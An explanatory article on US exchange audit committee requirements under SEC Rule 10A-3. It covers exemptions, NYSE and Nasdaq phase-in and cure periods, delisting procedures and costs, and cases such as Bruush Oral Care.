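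On August 13, 2026, the SEC issued notice of an NYSE proposal to give newly listed companies five years, instead of one, to set up an internal audit function. Dunshee (2026), in *IPOs*, quotes the exchange's reasons. New companies had complained that their managers had too many other obligations in the first year and that it was hard to design internal audit for a growing business. The NYSE thought that new directors also needed time to learn how the company worked. It still called internal audit "a key component of sound corporate governance", and argued that companies would build a better function if they had more time. These reasons support allowing more than one year, but none explains why the period should be five.

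The NYSE also argued that investors would have other protection in the meantime. The company would still have an audit committee and an outside auditor, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess internal controls. According to Dunshee, the exchange said that its internal audit requirement came before the Act and now supplements it. The dates don't fit this claim very well, since the NYSE filed section 303A with the SEC on August 16, 2002, about two weeks after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, and the SEC approved it more than a year later. The exchange's stronger point is that Nasdaq, its main competitor, has no internal audit requirement, so even a five-year wait would leave the NYSE's standard stricter.

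Opponents answered that a company's controls most need checking in its first years on the market. *Letter Type A*, a form letter in the SEC's file, notes that most newly public companies are exempt from having their auditor attest to their internal controls. It concludes that investors would have "absolutely no independent oversight" of those controls for five years. That goes too far, because the company would still have an audit committee, whose members would be independent within a year. But the committee would lose one of its main sources of information about whether the controls work, and at many companies no outside auditor would give an opinion on them either.

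The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's association, led the opposition. It has an interest in companies hiring internal auditors, as do some of the individuals listed in the SEC's *Comments on NYSE Rulemaking*, who are self-identified internal auditors. The institute first asked for more time to comment because the September 8 deadline was only three weeks after publication (IIA, *Request for Extension of the Comment Period*, 2026). By September 9 it was asking the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026).

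The SEC had not announced a decision by then. It had 45 days from publication to act, or up to 90 with an extension, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). Those periods end on October 2 and November 16 if counted from August 18, three weeks before the comment deadline. The one-year period applies unless the SEC approves the change.

The proposal is a small example of the competition over standards that the SEC described in the *Business Roundtable* case. The NYSE had asked more of companies than Nasdaq did for two decades, but when companies complained, it cited Nasdaq's lack of a requirement as a reason to ask less. It could make this proposal only because the internal audit requirement was its own addition to the SEC's rule. It could not have given new companies five years to find independent audit committee members, because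 the SEC's rule allows them one year at most.

### Who is exempt

Most of the exemptions in Rule 10A-3 are for companies whose legal structure does not fit an American audit committee, or that already have another body doing the same work. The SEC did not exempt small companies, because fraud occurs at them as well as at large ones.

**Foreign boards of auditors.** In some countries, including Japan and Italy, company law provides for a separate board of auditors, or individual statutory auditors, to watch over management and the accounts. A foreign private issuer with such a body doesn't also need an audit committee, because the SEC thought having both would be expensive and could lead to disputes about which had authority. The exemption applies only if the home country has standards for the body's independence, managers don't elect it, no executive officer sits on it, and it oversees the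 outside auditor as far as local law permits.

**Employee directors.** German law puts employees on the supervisory boards of large companies. Their salaries would disqualify them under the fee test, but the SEC accepted that they can be an independent check on management, which is the test's purpose. An employee of a foreign private issuer who is not an executive officer may therefore serve on its audit committee if local law, the company's governing documents or a labor agreement provides for it.

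**Controlling shareholders and governments.** Large shareholders often have representatives on audit committees abroad. The SEC lets such a representative attend a foreign private issuer's committee as a non-voting observer. A representative of a foreign government that owns part of the company can be a full member. In both cases the person must pass the fee test and can't be an executive officer. American companies asked for the observer exemption too, but the SEC refused because the exemption was meant only to accommodate foreign practice.

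A subsidiary that lists only bonds or similar securities can usually rely on its listed parent's audit committee. Many such subsidiaries exist only to issue those securities, so a second committee would add little. If the subsidiary lists common stock, it has its own public shareholders and needs its own committee.

**Passive issuers.** The rule exempts listed trusts that only hold assets, such as a pool of loans or rights to oil royalties, and pass the income on to investors. These trusts have no board of directors from which to form an audit committee. The rule also exempts exchange-traded funds set up as unit investment trusts, which have no board and no active management. Other exchange-traded funds do have boards, and the SEC kept them under the rule despite complaints that this would put them at a disadvantage.

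A company that uses one of the foreign exemptions must generally disclose this in its annual report and say whether it thinks the exemption materially harms the committee's ability to act independently. Subsidiaries and passive issuers don't have to report this, because the parent's committee already covers the subsidiary and investors would not expect a passive trust to have a committee.

The exchanges also make exceptions to their own standards. A foreign private issuer on the NYSE can follow its home country's practice on committee size, financial literacy and internal audit, but must still comply with Rule 10A-3. A controlled company, in which one person, group or company has more than half the votes for directors, does not need a majority of independent directors on its board but must still have an independent audit committee.

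### What an exchange can check on paper

An exchange can verify some of these requirements from public documents. The annual report names the committee's members, so anyone can count them and check whether one is the company's treasurer. The NYSE requires companies to post the committee's charter on their websites. Large shareholders have to report their stakes publicly, which is usually enough to show whether a director is within the 10 percent safe harbor.

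Other facts are precise but harder for the exchange to see. If a company pays consulting fees to a director's wife, the payments plainly break the rule and appear in the company's books, which the exchange does not have. The exchange can ask for information under the listing agreement, but it would first need some reason to suspect a payment. The company itself may not know that a director's family owns a supplier unless the director says so.

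Other requirements depend on the board's own judgment. The NYSE lets the board decide whether a director has a material relationship with the company and whether an audit committee member is financially literate. The exchange can confirm that the board made these decisions, but it would have trouble showing that a decision was wrong unless it was absurd. For example, a director who has been the chief executive's closest friend for thirty years can pass all the numerical tests, and the friendship counts against the director's independence only if the board decides it is material.

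The committee's powers are the hardest to check, although they are the reason for having the committee. Even if the charter gives the committee sole authority over the auditor and the minutes record a unanimous vote to appoint a firm, the finance chief may have chosen the firm and agreed the fee before the meeting. Employees may be afraid to use a well-written complaints procedure, so a year without complaints doesn't show that the accounts are clean. A committee that never hires its own lawyer may not have needed one, or may not have wanted to annoy the chief executive.

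The requirements an exchange can check make real oversight somewhat more likely. A member who gets no consulting fees from the company has less to lose by rejecting the finance chief's choice of auditor, and a committee with its own budget can hire a lawyer without asking the people it may be investigating. But a company can meet all of these requirements and still have a committee that approves whatever management proposes.

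## How violations are detected and how long a company has to correct them

Exchanges depend mainly on companies to report their own violations because much of the relevant information is hidden from them. Congress did not say how exchanges should check on companies after listing them, so the SEC made every exchange adopt a rule requiring a company to notify it once an executive officer becomes aware of a material failure to meet the audit committee requirements.

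The SEC defines executive officers as the president, the vice presidents in charge of main units or functions such as sales or finance, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Outside directors are not executive officers. If a subsidiary hires an audit committee member's wife as a consultant, the company does not have to report this until an executive officer finds out. An executive who finds out may be reluctant to report it and lose a committee member who has been easy to work with.

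A company that had to confirm its compliance regularly would at least have to look for problems. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and the accounting firm PwC supported such a requirement. Nasdaq and others thought it redundant if companies already had to report violations, but that argument holds only for violations that an executive officer already knows about. The SEC declined to require confirmations, though it accepted that they could be part of an effective system.

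### Affirmations at the NYSE

The NYSE requires each listed US company to file an Annual Written Affirmation within 30 days of its annual shareholders' meeting (NYSE, 2026). In it, the chief executive certifies that the company complies with the exchange's governance standards. Foreign private issuers must file an affirmation within 30 days of sending their annual report to the SEC, but their chief executives don't have to certify it. Between annual filings, a company must file an interim affirmation within five business days after any of the events listed on the form.

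The NYSE also tightened its notice rule in 2009. Until then, a chief executive had to notify the exchange in writing after any executive officer learned of "material" noncompliance with the governance standards. The NYSE changed this to "any" noncompliance, which is stricter than the SEC's rule. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2009) describes two comment letters opposing the change, from the law firm Davis Polk and the Investment Company Institute, a trade association for funds. Both supported most of the NYSE's other governance changes that year. They argued that companies should not have to report minor or accidental breaches, and that investors might overlook serious violations among the trivial ones.

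Davis Polk was also concerned about the "BC" mark, for "below compliance", that the NYSE adds to the ticker symbol of a company that breaks its governance standards. The mark does not show how serious the violation is, so investors might think a company with a small problem was about to lose its listing. The SEC answered that investors could find the reason on the NYSE's website, and it thought the exchange could reasonably expect companies to report their violations. The SEC's answer addresses the complaint about the mark but not the worry that reports of minor violations would hide reports of major ones.

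The change still makes detection more likely. Under the old wording, executives who did not want to report a violation could decide it was not material. This matters for audit committees because even a $500 consulting fee, which looks immaterial at a large company, disqualifies a member.

### What Nasdaq hears and what it finds

Nasdaq Rule 5625 requires a company to notify the exchange promptly after an executive officer becomes aware of "any noncompliance" with Nasdaq's governance rules. The SEC's order on Nasdaq's rules in the Federal Register (2024) confirms that this duty also covers newly listed companies. A company that wants time to replace an audit committee member must give notice "immediately upon learning" of the problem.

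A company must file a Form 8-K, the SEC's public report for important events between regular financial reports, when it tells its exchange about a violation of the listing standards or receives notice of one. Investors can then learn of the violation even if the exchange takes no further action.

Exchange staff also look for violations themselves. *Warning*, a client bulletin from the law firm Cooley, describes a Nasdaq company that announced an audit committee member's resignation on a Form 8-K. The form did not explain how the company would fill the seat, so Nasdaq called to ask. The company had already chosen another director as the replacement and expected to appoint her within hours. It asked for 24 hours to do so, but Nasdaq sent a deficiency notice immediately after the call.

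The lawyer thought this was harsh, and the case dates from the early years of Rule 10A-3. But it shows that an exchange can find an empty seat without waiting for the company to report it, because companies announce directors' resignations publicly. Exchange staff would find it much harder to notice that a sitting member had stopped being independent. The SEC gave the example of a committee member who is a partner in a law firm that does no work for the listed company. If the company then buys one of the law firm's clients, the partner fails the fee test, although she and the company may not have realized that the purchase would affect her seat.

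Newly listed companies, like foreign ones, must tell investors if they rely on an exemption from Rule 10A-3, and must assess how it affects the audit committee. Most US companies must also include this in the materials they send shareholders before director elections. Investor groups told the SEC that the assessment would be useful, while several companies and law firms objected to it. A company has little reason to describe its own committee as compromised, so the statement that it relies on an exemption, which exchange staff can also read, is probably more useful than the assessment.

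### The first year after listing

A newly listed company does not need a fully independent audit committee on its first day. Before an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, its board often consists of founders, executives and venture capital investors. Independent candidates may hesitate to join before they know whether the offering will go ahead. The SEC also thought some committees would work better during the transition if they kept a few members who knew the company's history.

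It first proposed to exempt one committee member for 90 days. Most commenters thought this was too strict, and the SEC settled on three steps:

- at least one independent member when the company lists;
- a majority of independent members within 90 days after its registration statement takes effect;
- a fully independent committee within one year after the registration statement takes effect.

A company files a registration statement with the SEC before selling shares to the public. If the statement takes effect on March 1, 2027, a majority of the company's audit committee must be independent by May 30, 2027, and the whole committee by March 1, 2028.

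The exchanges also phase in their three-member minimum, but they count from the first day of trading. The company needs one member on that day, two within 90 days and three within a year. If the company in the example starts trading on March 2, 2027, it needs a second member by May 31 and a third by March 2, 2028. The financial expertise requirement is not phased in, so if a company starts with one member, that member must be independent and have the required background in accounting or finance.

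The NYSE has let new companies start with fewer than three audit committee members since 2009, and Nasdaq has done so since 2024. Before 2024, a new Nasdaq company needed three members from the start, but only one had to be independent, so insiders could fill the other two seats. The SEC described Nasdaq's change as a reasonable accommodation for new companies, but it may also improve oversight. An independent director who is the sole member has a lot of work, but two insiders can't outvote her. Companies can still choose to start with three members, only one of them independent.

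The phase-in periods are shorter or unavailable for companies that have had more time to prepare:

| Company | Independence | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Listing with an IPO, and not already required to file reports with the SEC | One at listing, a majority within 90 days, all within a year | One at listing, two within 90 days, three within a year |
| Shares already registered with the SEC but not listed on an exchange | All members from listing | One at listing, two within 90 days, three within a year |
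| Emerging from bankruptcy | All members from listing | From listing |
| No longer qualifies as a foreign private issuer | SEC's tests apply throughout; six months to meet the exchange's own tests | Within six months |

If the company in the example closes its accounts at the end of December, its auditor will do much of the first full audit after the listing during the one-year grace period, before March 1, 2028. One of the three people overseeing that audit could still be an executive or a representative of a large investor. The SEC accepted this because it did not want the committee requirement to discourage companies from going public. In 2003 it estimated that about 5 percent of listed companies would have to disclose that they were relying on the exemption.

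### When a seat falls empty

A cure period is the time a company has to correct a violation before the exchange can delist it. Congress did not say how long it should be. CalPERS and PwC were among the commenters who wanted the SEC to set a limit, such as 30 or 90 days. The NYSE and the American Bar Association wanted each exchange to decide for itself. The SEC set no limit but said it expected the exchanges to have definite time periods. It also warned that an exchange could not use its procedures to give a company an extended waiver.

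Nasdaq's correction periods are in Rule 5605(c)(4), and Nasdaq (2024) gives the current text in an SEC filing. If one audit committee seat becomes vacant, the company has until its next annual shareholders' meeting or one year after the vacancy, whichever comes first, to correct the problem. If the meeting takes place within 180 days of the vacancy, the company has 180 days from the vacancy instead.

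Suppose a committee member resigns on January 10, 2027. The deadline depends on the date of the next annual meeting:

| Next annual meeting | Deadline to fill the seat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2027 | July 9, 2027 | The meeting falls within 180 days, so the company gets 180 days |
| October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | The meeting falls after the 180 days but within a year |
| None by January 10, 2028 | January 10, 2028 | The one-year limit applies |

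Nasdaq added the 180-day minimum in 2006. Before that, a company that lost a member on January 10 and held its annual meeting on January 20 would have had only ten days to find a replacement, while one with a December meeting would have had eleven months. Posner noted in *SEC approves change in Nasdaq cure period for insufficient independent directors* that the change would especially help companies that lost a member shortly before their annual meeting.

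### When a member stops being independent

The 180-day minimum does not apply to a member who stays on the committee after losing their independence. Under the SEC's rule, an exchange may let such a member stay only until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first. If the member in the example had lost her independence on January 10 instead of resigning, and the annual meeting was on May 1, she would have to leave the committee by May 1 rather than July 9.

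The member must also have lost her independence for a reason outside her reasonable control. The law partner meets this condition if the company buys one of her firm's clients, but a director who accepts a consulting job from the company does not. The company can fix the problem by replacing the member or ending the disqualifying relationship, for example by having the newly acquired business change law firms.

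Nasdaq can give companies more time to fill an empty seat than to replace a member who is no longer independent, because Rule 10A-3 sets no minimum committee size. If one of three members resigns and the other two are independent, the company still complies with the SEC's rule and violates only Nasdaq's own three-member requirement. If a member is no longer independent, the company violates the SEC's rule, and Posner pointed out that the 2006 change did not let such a member stay longer than that rule allows.

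The period runs from the event that caused the problem, not from its discovery. Suppose the company buys the law firm's client on June 1, 2027, and holds its annual meeting every May 1. The partner can stay on the committee until May 1, 2028. If nobody notices the conflict until February 2028, the company has about three months to deal with it, and if nobody notices until June 2028, the period has already ended. Companies therefore have a good reason to check their directors' ties before they make an acquisition.

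### Two problems at once

Nasdaq gives a company an automatic period to fill an empty audit committee seat only when there is "one vacancy". If two of the three members resign together, the company has to rely on Nasdaq's general procedures for companies that fall short of its standards, which include notice and a chance to be heard before delisting. The company may still get time to recruit, but the length of that time isn't fixed in advance.

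The rule also prevents a company from using both periods at once. If one member has resigned and the company keeps another who is no longer independent, it can't use the cure period for the empty seat. Removing the second member doesn't help, because the company would then have two empty seats. These limits make sense because the reason to allow time to fill a single vacancy is that two independent members are still doing the work.

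The wording of the rule does not clearly prevent a company from using the periods one after the other. A member who lost her independence on January 10, 2027, could stay until an annual meeting on October 1, then leave a vacancy. If Nasdaq counted that as a new event, the company might have until its next annual meeting, in October 2028, to fill the seat. The committee would then have had fewer than three independent members for more than 20 months. However, Nasdaq could decide that the vacancy was part of the original problem.

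### How the NYSE handles the same cases

The NYSE relies more on the SEC's rule and sets fewer fixed dates. Its listing standards give companies the opportunity to cure violations that Rule 10A-3 provides, so a member who loses her independence for reasons outside her control can stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever is earlier. She would have to leave an NYSE company's committee on May 1, just as she would at a Nasdaq company.

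Unlike Nasdaq's standards, the NYSE's set no deadline for filling an empty audit committee seat, and they have no separate provision for two vacancies. The company has to notify the exchange, and how long it has to find a replacement depends on how the exchange handles the case. The NYSE does set fixed periods for other requirements. For its rule on recovering executives' pay, it can allow a company six months to comply and then another six, both at its "sole discretion", according to a notice from the SEC (2023).

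The NYSE puts some public pressure on companies while they look for a new committee member. According to its website in 2009, the exchange added a company to its list of noncompliant companies seven business days after notifying it of the violation. If a director's death or illness caused the violation, the company had six months from the event before it was listed. A company whose committee member died on January 10 would therefore go on the list on July 10, one day after Nasdaq's 180-day minimum would run out. If the member had resigned instead, the company might be listed before the end of January, while the exchange was still giving it time to recruit.

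### Nasdaq closes a gap in 2024

Until August 2024, Nasdaq's written rules did not say whether a company could use a cure period right after its phase-in period ended. A company could have spent its first year on the market without forming a full committee, then asked for up to another year to correct the problem. Nasdaq already refused such requests in practice, and the 2024 change added the refusal to its rules. It explained in its filing, published by the SEC, that a cure period at that point would amount to a longer phase-in. Nasdaq's staff now issues a delisting determination to a company that fails to comply by the end of its phase-in period.

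The SEC received no comment letters on the proposal and approved it on August 26, 2024. It thought the refusal was reasonable because the company had already had a phase-in period and failed to comply throughout it.

A company can still get a cure period if it had a full committee at some point during the phase-in and then lost a member. Nasdaq does not treat the company as deficient until the phase-in ends, but it counts the cure period from the day the company fell short. Suppose the company whose registration statement took effect on March 1, 2027 has three independent members by September, and one resigns on December 1. The company is not in violation until its phase-in ends in March 2028. If its annual meeting is in April 2028, it has until May 29, which is 180 days after the resignation. If it holds no annual meeting before December 1, 2028, that date is the deadline.

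This gives new companies a reason to fill their committees early, but it could also reward a company for complying very briefly. A company that appoints its third member in January 2028 and loses him in February can still get a cure period, while a company that never found a third member can't. Counting the cure period from the resignation limits this advantage, because the period has already started by the time the phase-in ends. The first company's earlier appointment is also some evidence that it can recruit another suitable director.

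The NYSE adopted most of the same phase-in rules in 2009 but, according to Nasdaq's filing, did not include this limit on cure periods.

### Is a year too long?

The case for a long cure period is stronger for some violations than for others. If one of three audit committee members resigns, the other two can still question the auditor and replace it if necessary. The committee loses some expertise and has fewer people to share the work, but managers gain no vote on it. A 30-day deadline for filling the seat could lead the board to pick whoever was available, and a weak member might then stay for years.

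But many companies need much less than a year. In Cooley's example, the company already had a suitable director on its board and could move her onto the committee the same day. A company that has to recruit from outside needs longer, though probably less than a year in most cases. Under the 90-day limit that some commenters wanted, a company that lost a member on January 10, 2027, would have had until April 10. Nasdaq gives it at least three more months. January is also a busy time for audit committees because many companies' auditors are finishing the previous year's accounts.

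Leniency is harder to defend for a member who is no longer independent, because she can still vote on choosing the auditor, setting its fee and settling its disagreements with management. The SEC was reasonably concerned that the company might need time to replace her or end the relationship that compromised her independence, but she does not need to keep her vote during that time. The SEC could have required her to sit out decisions about the auditor during the cure period, or made her a non-voting observer, as it did for controlling shareholders' representatives at foreign companies.

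The NYSE lets a compensation committee member who loses her independence stay only while most of the other members are still independent. Neither the SEC's rule nor Nasdaq's has that condition for audit committees. If a single acquisition disqualified two of an audit committee's three members, both could apparently stay until the next annual meeting and outvote the third. If two members resigned instead, the committee would have one independent member and no conflicted ones, but Nasdaq would give the company no automatic cure period.

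A shorter standard period, with more time for companies that could show they were actively recruiting, would suit most vacancies better than a year. But the exchange would have to decide which companies deserved an extension, and it earns fees from all of them. Nasdaq's fixed periods are generous, but investors can work out the deadline from the dates of the vacancy and the annual meeting. At the NYSE, investors can see that a company is out of compliance, but they can't work out from the listing standards when it has to fill the seat.

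## Delisting and lesser penalties, and how often they are used

If a company's audit committee still does not comply when the cure period ends, the exchange starts to delist the company. Delisting takes at least a few weeks, and can take more than a year if the company asks for a hearing and then appeals. Nasdaq's full procedure is in the rulebook chapter *Failure to Meet Listing Standards*. The NYSE's procedure has fewer stages.

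### From the first letter to removal

Nasdaq's listing staff begin the process by sending the company a deficiency notice, a letter identifying the rule it has broken. The notice gives the end date of any automatic cure period. A company without a cure period, for example because two audit committee members resigned together, can send the staff a plan for complying. The staff may accept the plan and allow up to 180 days from the date of the notice, or reject it and move to delist the company.

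The company must announce the notice publicly, naming the rule and describing each of Nasdaq's reasons. A US company generally does this under Item 3.01 of Form 8-K. If the company doesn't make the announcement in time, Nasdaq halts trading in its shares and can publish the information itself.

If the company hasn't fixed the problem by the end of the cure period, Nasdaq staff issue a delisting determination, which sets a date for suspending trading. A company that requests a hearing in time can normally keep trading until a panel decides. The panel has at least two members, none of whom work for Nasdaq or have other ties to it, and a hearing usually lasts an hour. The panel can delist the company, find that it now complies, or give it more time. If the panel decides to delist, trading normally stops at once, even if the company appeals.

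Appeals go to the Nasdaq Listing and Hearing Review Council, whose members Nasdaq's board appoints. The council decides most appeals from the written record. Nasdaq's board can review the council's decision if a director asks, but the listed company cannot require a review.

| Step at Nasdaq | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company announces the deficiency notice | 4 business days after receiving it |
| Company sends a plan, if it has no automatic cure period | 45 days after the notice |
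| Company requests a hearing and pays $20,000 | 7 days after the delisting determination |
| Hearing takes place | Within 45 days of the request, if practicable |
| Panel's longest extension | 180 days after the determination |
| Company appeals to the council and pays $15,000 | 15 days after the panel's decision |
| Council's longest extension | 360 days after the determination |
| Delisting takes effect | 10 days after Nasdaq files Form 25 |

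Form 25 is the notice to the SEC that removes a security from an exchange. Nasdaq files the form after the appeals are over and Nasdaq has announced its final decision. The delisting doesn't need the SEC's approval, but the SEC can postpone it.

A company can also ask the SEC to review the exchange's final decision. Under section 19 of the Exchange Act, the SEC considers whether the exchange's grounds for delisting exist in fact, whether the exchange followed its own rules, and whether it applied them consistently with the purposes of the Act. Asking for a review does not by itself keep the shares trading. If the SEC upholds the delisting, the company can go to a federal appeals court.

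With extensions, a company could stay listed with a two-member audit committee for almost two years. Suppose a committee member resigns on January 10, 2027, and the company holds no annual meeting in the following year, so its cure period ends on January 10, 2028. If the staff issue a delisting determination the next day, the panel can give the company until July 9, 2028, to fill the seat, and the council can give it until January 5, 2029. The company would have to persuade both bodies that it deserved the time. The SEC's warning against extended waivers might not prevent such a long delay, because the two remaining members would still satisfy Rule 10A-3.

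At the NYSE, a company has ten business days to request a review of a delisting decision and must pay $20,000 for it, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2006). A committee of the exchange's board hears the case at least 25 business days after the request. The shares usually keep trading in the meantime, but the staff can suspend trading immediately to protect investors. The NYSE also issues a press release as soon as its staff decide to delist, before the company can challenge the decision.

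### Reprimand letters and the ticker mark

Both exchanges can punish some violations without delisting the company. Nasdaq's staff, or the bodies that hear appeals, can issue a public reprimand letter if they think delisting would be inappropriate. They consider whether the violation was accidental, whether it harmed shareholders, and whether it has been corrected. They also consider whether the company reasonably relied on an outside adviser and whether it has broken the rules before. The company must announce the letter and can request a hearing to contest it.

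Nasdaq does not allow reprimand letters for violations of standards that Rule 10A-3 requires, such as the ban on committee members taking consulting fees from the company. This follows from the 2002 Act's ban on listing noncompliant companies, because a reprimanded company would still be listed. The restriction doesn't seem to cover requirements that Nasdaq added itself, such as the three-member minimum, so a company whose audit committee has only two members, both independent, could apparently get a letter.

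The NYSE has a similar range of penalties. In its 2009 order on the exchange's governance standards, the SEC said the NYSE could respond to missing disclosures by adding the "below compliance" mark to a company's ticker symbol, issuing a public reprimand letter or, in appropriate cases, delisting the company. The mark has an advantage over a letter because it stays next to the symbol until the company complies, while investors may miss or forget a single announcement.

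Nasdaq has no formal penalty between publicity and delisting for a breach of the independence tests. Publicity does the company some harm within days, but not much if investors don't care who sits on the committee. The company can avoid delisting, which is a severe penalty, by appointing someone suitable, even at the last moment.

### What happened at Bruush Oral Care

Bruush Oral Care, a small Canadian company that sold electric toothbrushes, listed on Nasdaq in 2022. On April 12, 2023, one of its directors resigned from the board, and therefore the audit committee. Nasdaq gave the company until April 12, 2024, to comply again.

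In July 2023, Nasdaq's staff told Bruush that, because of its share price and finances, they would suspend its shares on July 31 unless it appealed. Bruush said it would appeal, according to Becker's Dental's *Bruush Oral Care to be delisted from Nasdaq*. By the spring of 2024, it faced delisting again because its share price was too low, and it was also late with its annual report. Moomoo's *Bruush Oral Care Risks Nasdaq Delisting* reported that a hearings panel would consider the case on April 25 and that the company planned to submit a compliance plan by April 5.

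The company had spent a year with one audit committee seat to fill, and it reached the deadline with two vacant. The committee's chair, Kia Besharat, resigned from the committee on April 10, two days before the cure period ended, because he did not meet the independence requirements. He remained on the board as an independent director, according to a summary of the company's filing by Moomoo, a stock-trading platform. This is possible because the tests for audit committee members are stricter than those for other directors.

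On April 15, Nasdaq notified Bruush that the audit committee violation was an additional reason to delist it. Nasdaq's staff keep checking a company while its case is before a panel, and if they find another violation that could lead to delisting, they tell the company to address it at the same hearing.

Nasdaq (2025) announced on May 23 of the following year that it would delist Bruush's common stock and warrants. Trading can stop long before the announcement, since Nasdaq normally suspends the shares when a panel decides to delist and files Form 25 only after the time for appeals expires. The case shows how an audit committee violation enters the delisting process, but it offers little evidence of whether Nasdaq would have delisted Bruush for that violation alone, because the company's share price and late report were already enough.

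Most companies that lose a director are in less trouble than this. Douglas Maine, a director of the technology company Veea, died on June 1, 2026, and Veea notified Nasdaq the next day. According to edgar.tools, a service that tracks SEC filings, his death left Veea with three independent directors on a board of six, one short of a majority, and below Nasdaq's requirements for its committees. Nasdaq granted a cure period, which under its rules gave Veea until at least late November. Appointing one independent director qualified for the committee seat would restore compliance.

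### How often exchanges delist companies for this

There seems to be no public count of audit committee notices, or of companies delisted for an audit committee violation alone. The available figures cover broader categories but suggest that both are rare.

Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, sorted the delisting notices that companies reported on Form 8-K by reason. Dunshee (2025), in *Delisting Notices*, gives the results:

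| Reason | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| Share price, market value or financial condition | About 56% |
| Late financial reports | About 21% |
| Mostly voluntary withdrawals during mergers | About 16% |
| Public-interest concerns and failed acquisition vehicles | About 5.1% |
| Governance and shareholder rights | About 4.5% |

The governance category includes failures to hold annual meetings (1.8 percent of all notices) and problems with the makeup of the board (1.4 percent). Audit committee vacancies presumably fall mainly under board makeup, which would make them at most about one notice in seventy.

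Delistings are harder to break down by cause. edgar.tools' *Most delistings aren't failures* counted 917 Form 25 filings by exchanges in the year to June 2026. Most followed mergers or the repayment of bonds. In 139 cases, or 15 percent, the exchange removed a security because it no longer met the listing standards. If board problems caused the same share of these removals as of the notices, they would account for about two a year. The real number is probably lower, because a company can appoint a director much more easily than it can raise its share price.

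These numbers may be low because the threat of delisting works so well that exchanges rarely have to carry it out, or because many violations go undetected. Both are probably true to some extent. An exchange can easily notice an empty committee seat, so the small number of notices is fairly good evidence that companies keep their seats filled. It is much weaker evidence that committee members take no secret consulting fees, or that committees choose the auditor themselves instead of leaving the choice to the finance chief.

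### What delisting costs

Dealers can usually still trade a delisted company's shares outside the exchanges, but selling them becomes slower and more expensive. One measure of this is the spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will sell a share and the lower price at which they will buy it.

Harris, Panchapagesan and Werner (2008), in *Off but Not Gone*, followed 1,098 companies that Nasdaq delisted between 1999 and 2002 and whose shares then traded on the OTC Bulletin Board or the Pink Sheets. They compared trading before and after:

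| Measure | Before delisting | After delisting |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 12.1% of the price | 33.9% |
| Effective spread, based on actual trades | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Volatility | 4.4% | 14.3% |

The number of shares traded also fell by two-thirds. At these effective spreads, an investor who bought $10,000 of stock and then sold it would pay about $330 in trading costs before the delisting and $990 after it. The rise in volatility was mostly temporary.

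An earlier paper by the same three researchers and James Angel, *From Pink Slips to Pink Sheets* (Angel, Harris and colleagues, 2004), put the average loss to shareholders at 19 percent. The loss was related to how serious the violation was and how far down the hierarchy of markets the company fell.

Companies that left the NYSE fared much the same. Macey, O'Hara and Pompilio (2008), in *Down and Out in the Stock Market*, studied companies whose shares moved from the exchange to the Pink Sheets in 2002 and found that spreads tripled and volatility doubled. They also counted more than 9,000 companies that had left US stock markets since 1995, almost half of them involuntarily.

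Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Received a Nasdaq Delisting Notice* warns that delisting may force institutional investors to sell their shares and can put the company in default on its financing agreements. Dealers may also be unable to publish prices for the shares if the company stops filing public reports.

It is hard to know how much of the measured loss comes from delisting itself. Most delistings happen because the company's business is failing or its accounts are late, and its shares would probably become riskier and harder to trade anyway. Liu (2016), in *The Real Effects of NASDAQ Delistings*, called the problems of separating cause from effect "obvious and formidable". For violations between 2000 and 2009, Liu compared delisted companies with others that broke the rules but regained compliance. This helps, but the companies that recovered may have been healthier to begin with.

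So a 19 percent loss is a poor forecast for a large, profitable company delisted over its audit committee. But even a much smaller loss would make compliance worthwhile. If delisting reduced the value of a $2 billion company by only 1 percent, the loss would be $20 million, while another director might cost $300,000 a year. The company therefore has good reason to fill the seat, unless it cannot find a suitable person or its managers have something to hide.

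The threat of delisting is weakest for companies like Bruush. If a company is likely to lose its listing over its share price anyway, finding an audit committee member won't save the listing, and a qualified person may not want to join. Yet its investors especially need a good audit committee, because managers of a struggling company may be tempted to make the accounts look better than they are.

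### A threat that came before an agreement

A dispute with China is a more direct test of whether the threat of losing US trading changes behavior. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit companies on US markets. Chinese authorities largely kept the board from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, while Chinese companies that used those firms continued to trade in New York.

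In December 2020, Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban US trading in a company's securities if, for three years in a row, the board could not fully inspect the company's auditor because of a foreign government's position. The board signed an inspection agreement with the Chinese authorities in August 2022 and announced that December that it had obtained complete access for the first time. At that point no trading ban had taken effect, and under the original timetable the first bans were still more than a year away.

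The order of events suggests that the threat mattered, especially since years of negotiation before the Act had achieved little, but China may have had other reasons to reassure foreign investors in 2022. Some companies also left instead of waiting for a solution. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would delist from the NYSE.

The Act's threat was also stronger than an ordinary delisting. It covered trading outside the exchanges, so a company could not move its shares to the OTC markets. The SEC had to impose the ban once the conditions were met, so no exchange had to choose between enforcing a rule and keeping a customer. Because many large Chinese companies faced a ban at once, the Chinese government had a reason to give way. Threatening to delist a single company with an empty audit committee seat puts no such pressure on a government,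 but the company can fill the seat without anyone else's permission.

In both cases, the party under threat had time to comply and knew what would happen if it didn't. Those two conditions are much of the reason a severe penalty can work without being imposed. The threat is less convincing if companies expect the exchange to keep granting extensions. Macey and colleagues found that the time to delisting varied considerably, with some companies trading for months after they had failed to meet the NYSE's requirements. They argued that the process needed to change as exchanges became for-profit businesses.

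### The harm to shareholders

Congress required independent audit committees to protect investors, but when an exchange delists a company, its investors suffer most of the harm. They did not choose to leave a committee seat empty or pay a director a consulting fee, and they may not have known about the problem until the company announced the notice. Gelter and Thel, two law professors, argued on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2024) that delisting is harsh and typically unnecessary, since the SEC has other enforcement tools.

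Delisting all of a company's securities also releases it from Rule 10A-3. The remaining shareholders can be left with shares that are harder to sell, and the company is free to put its finance chief on the audit committee.

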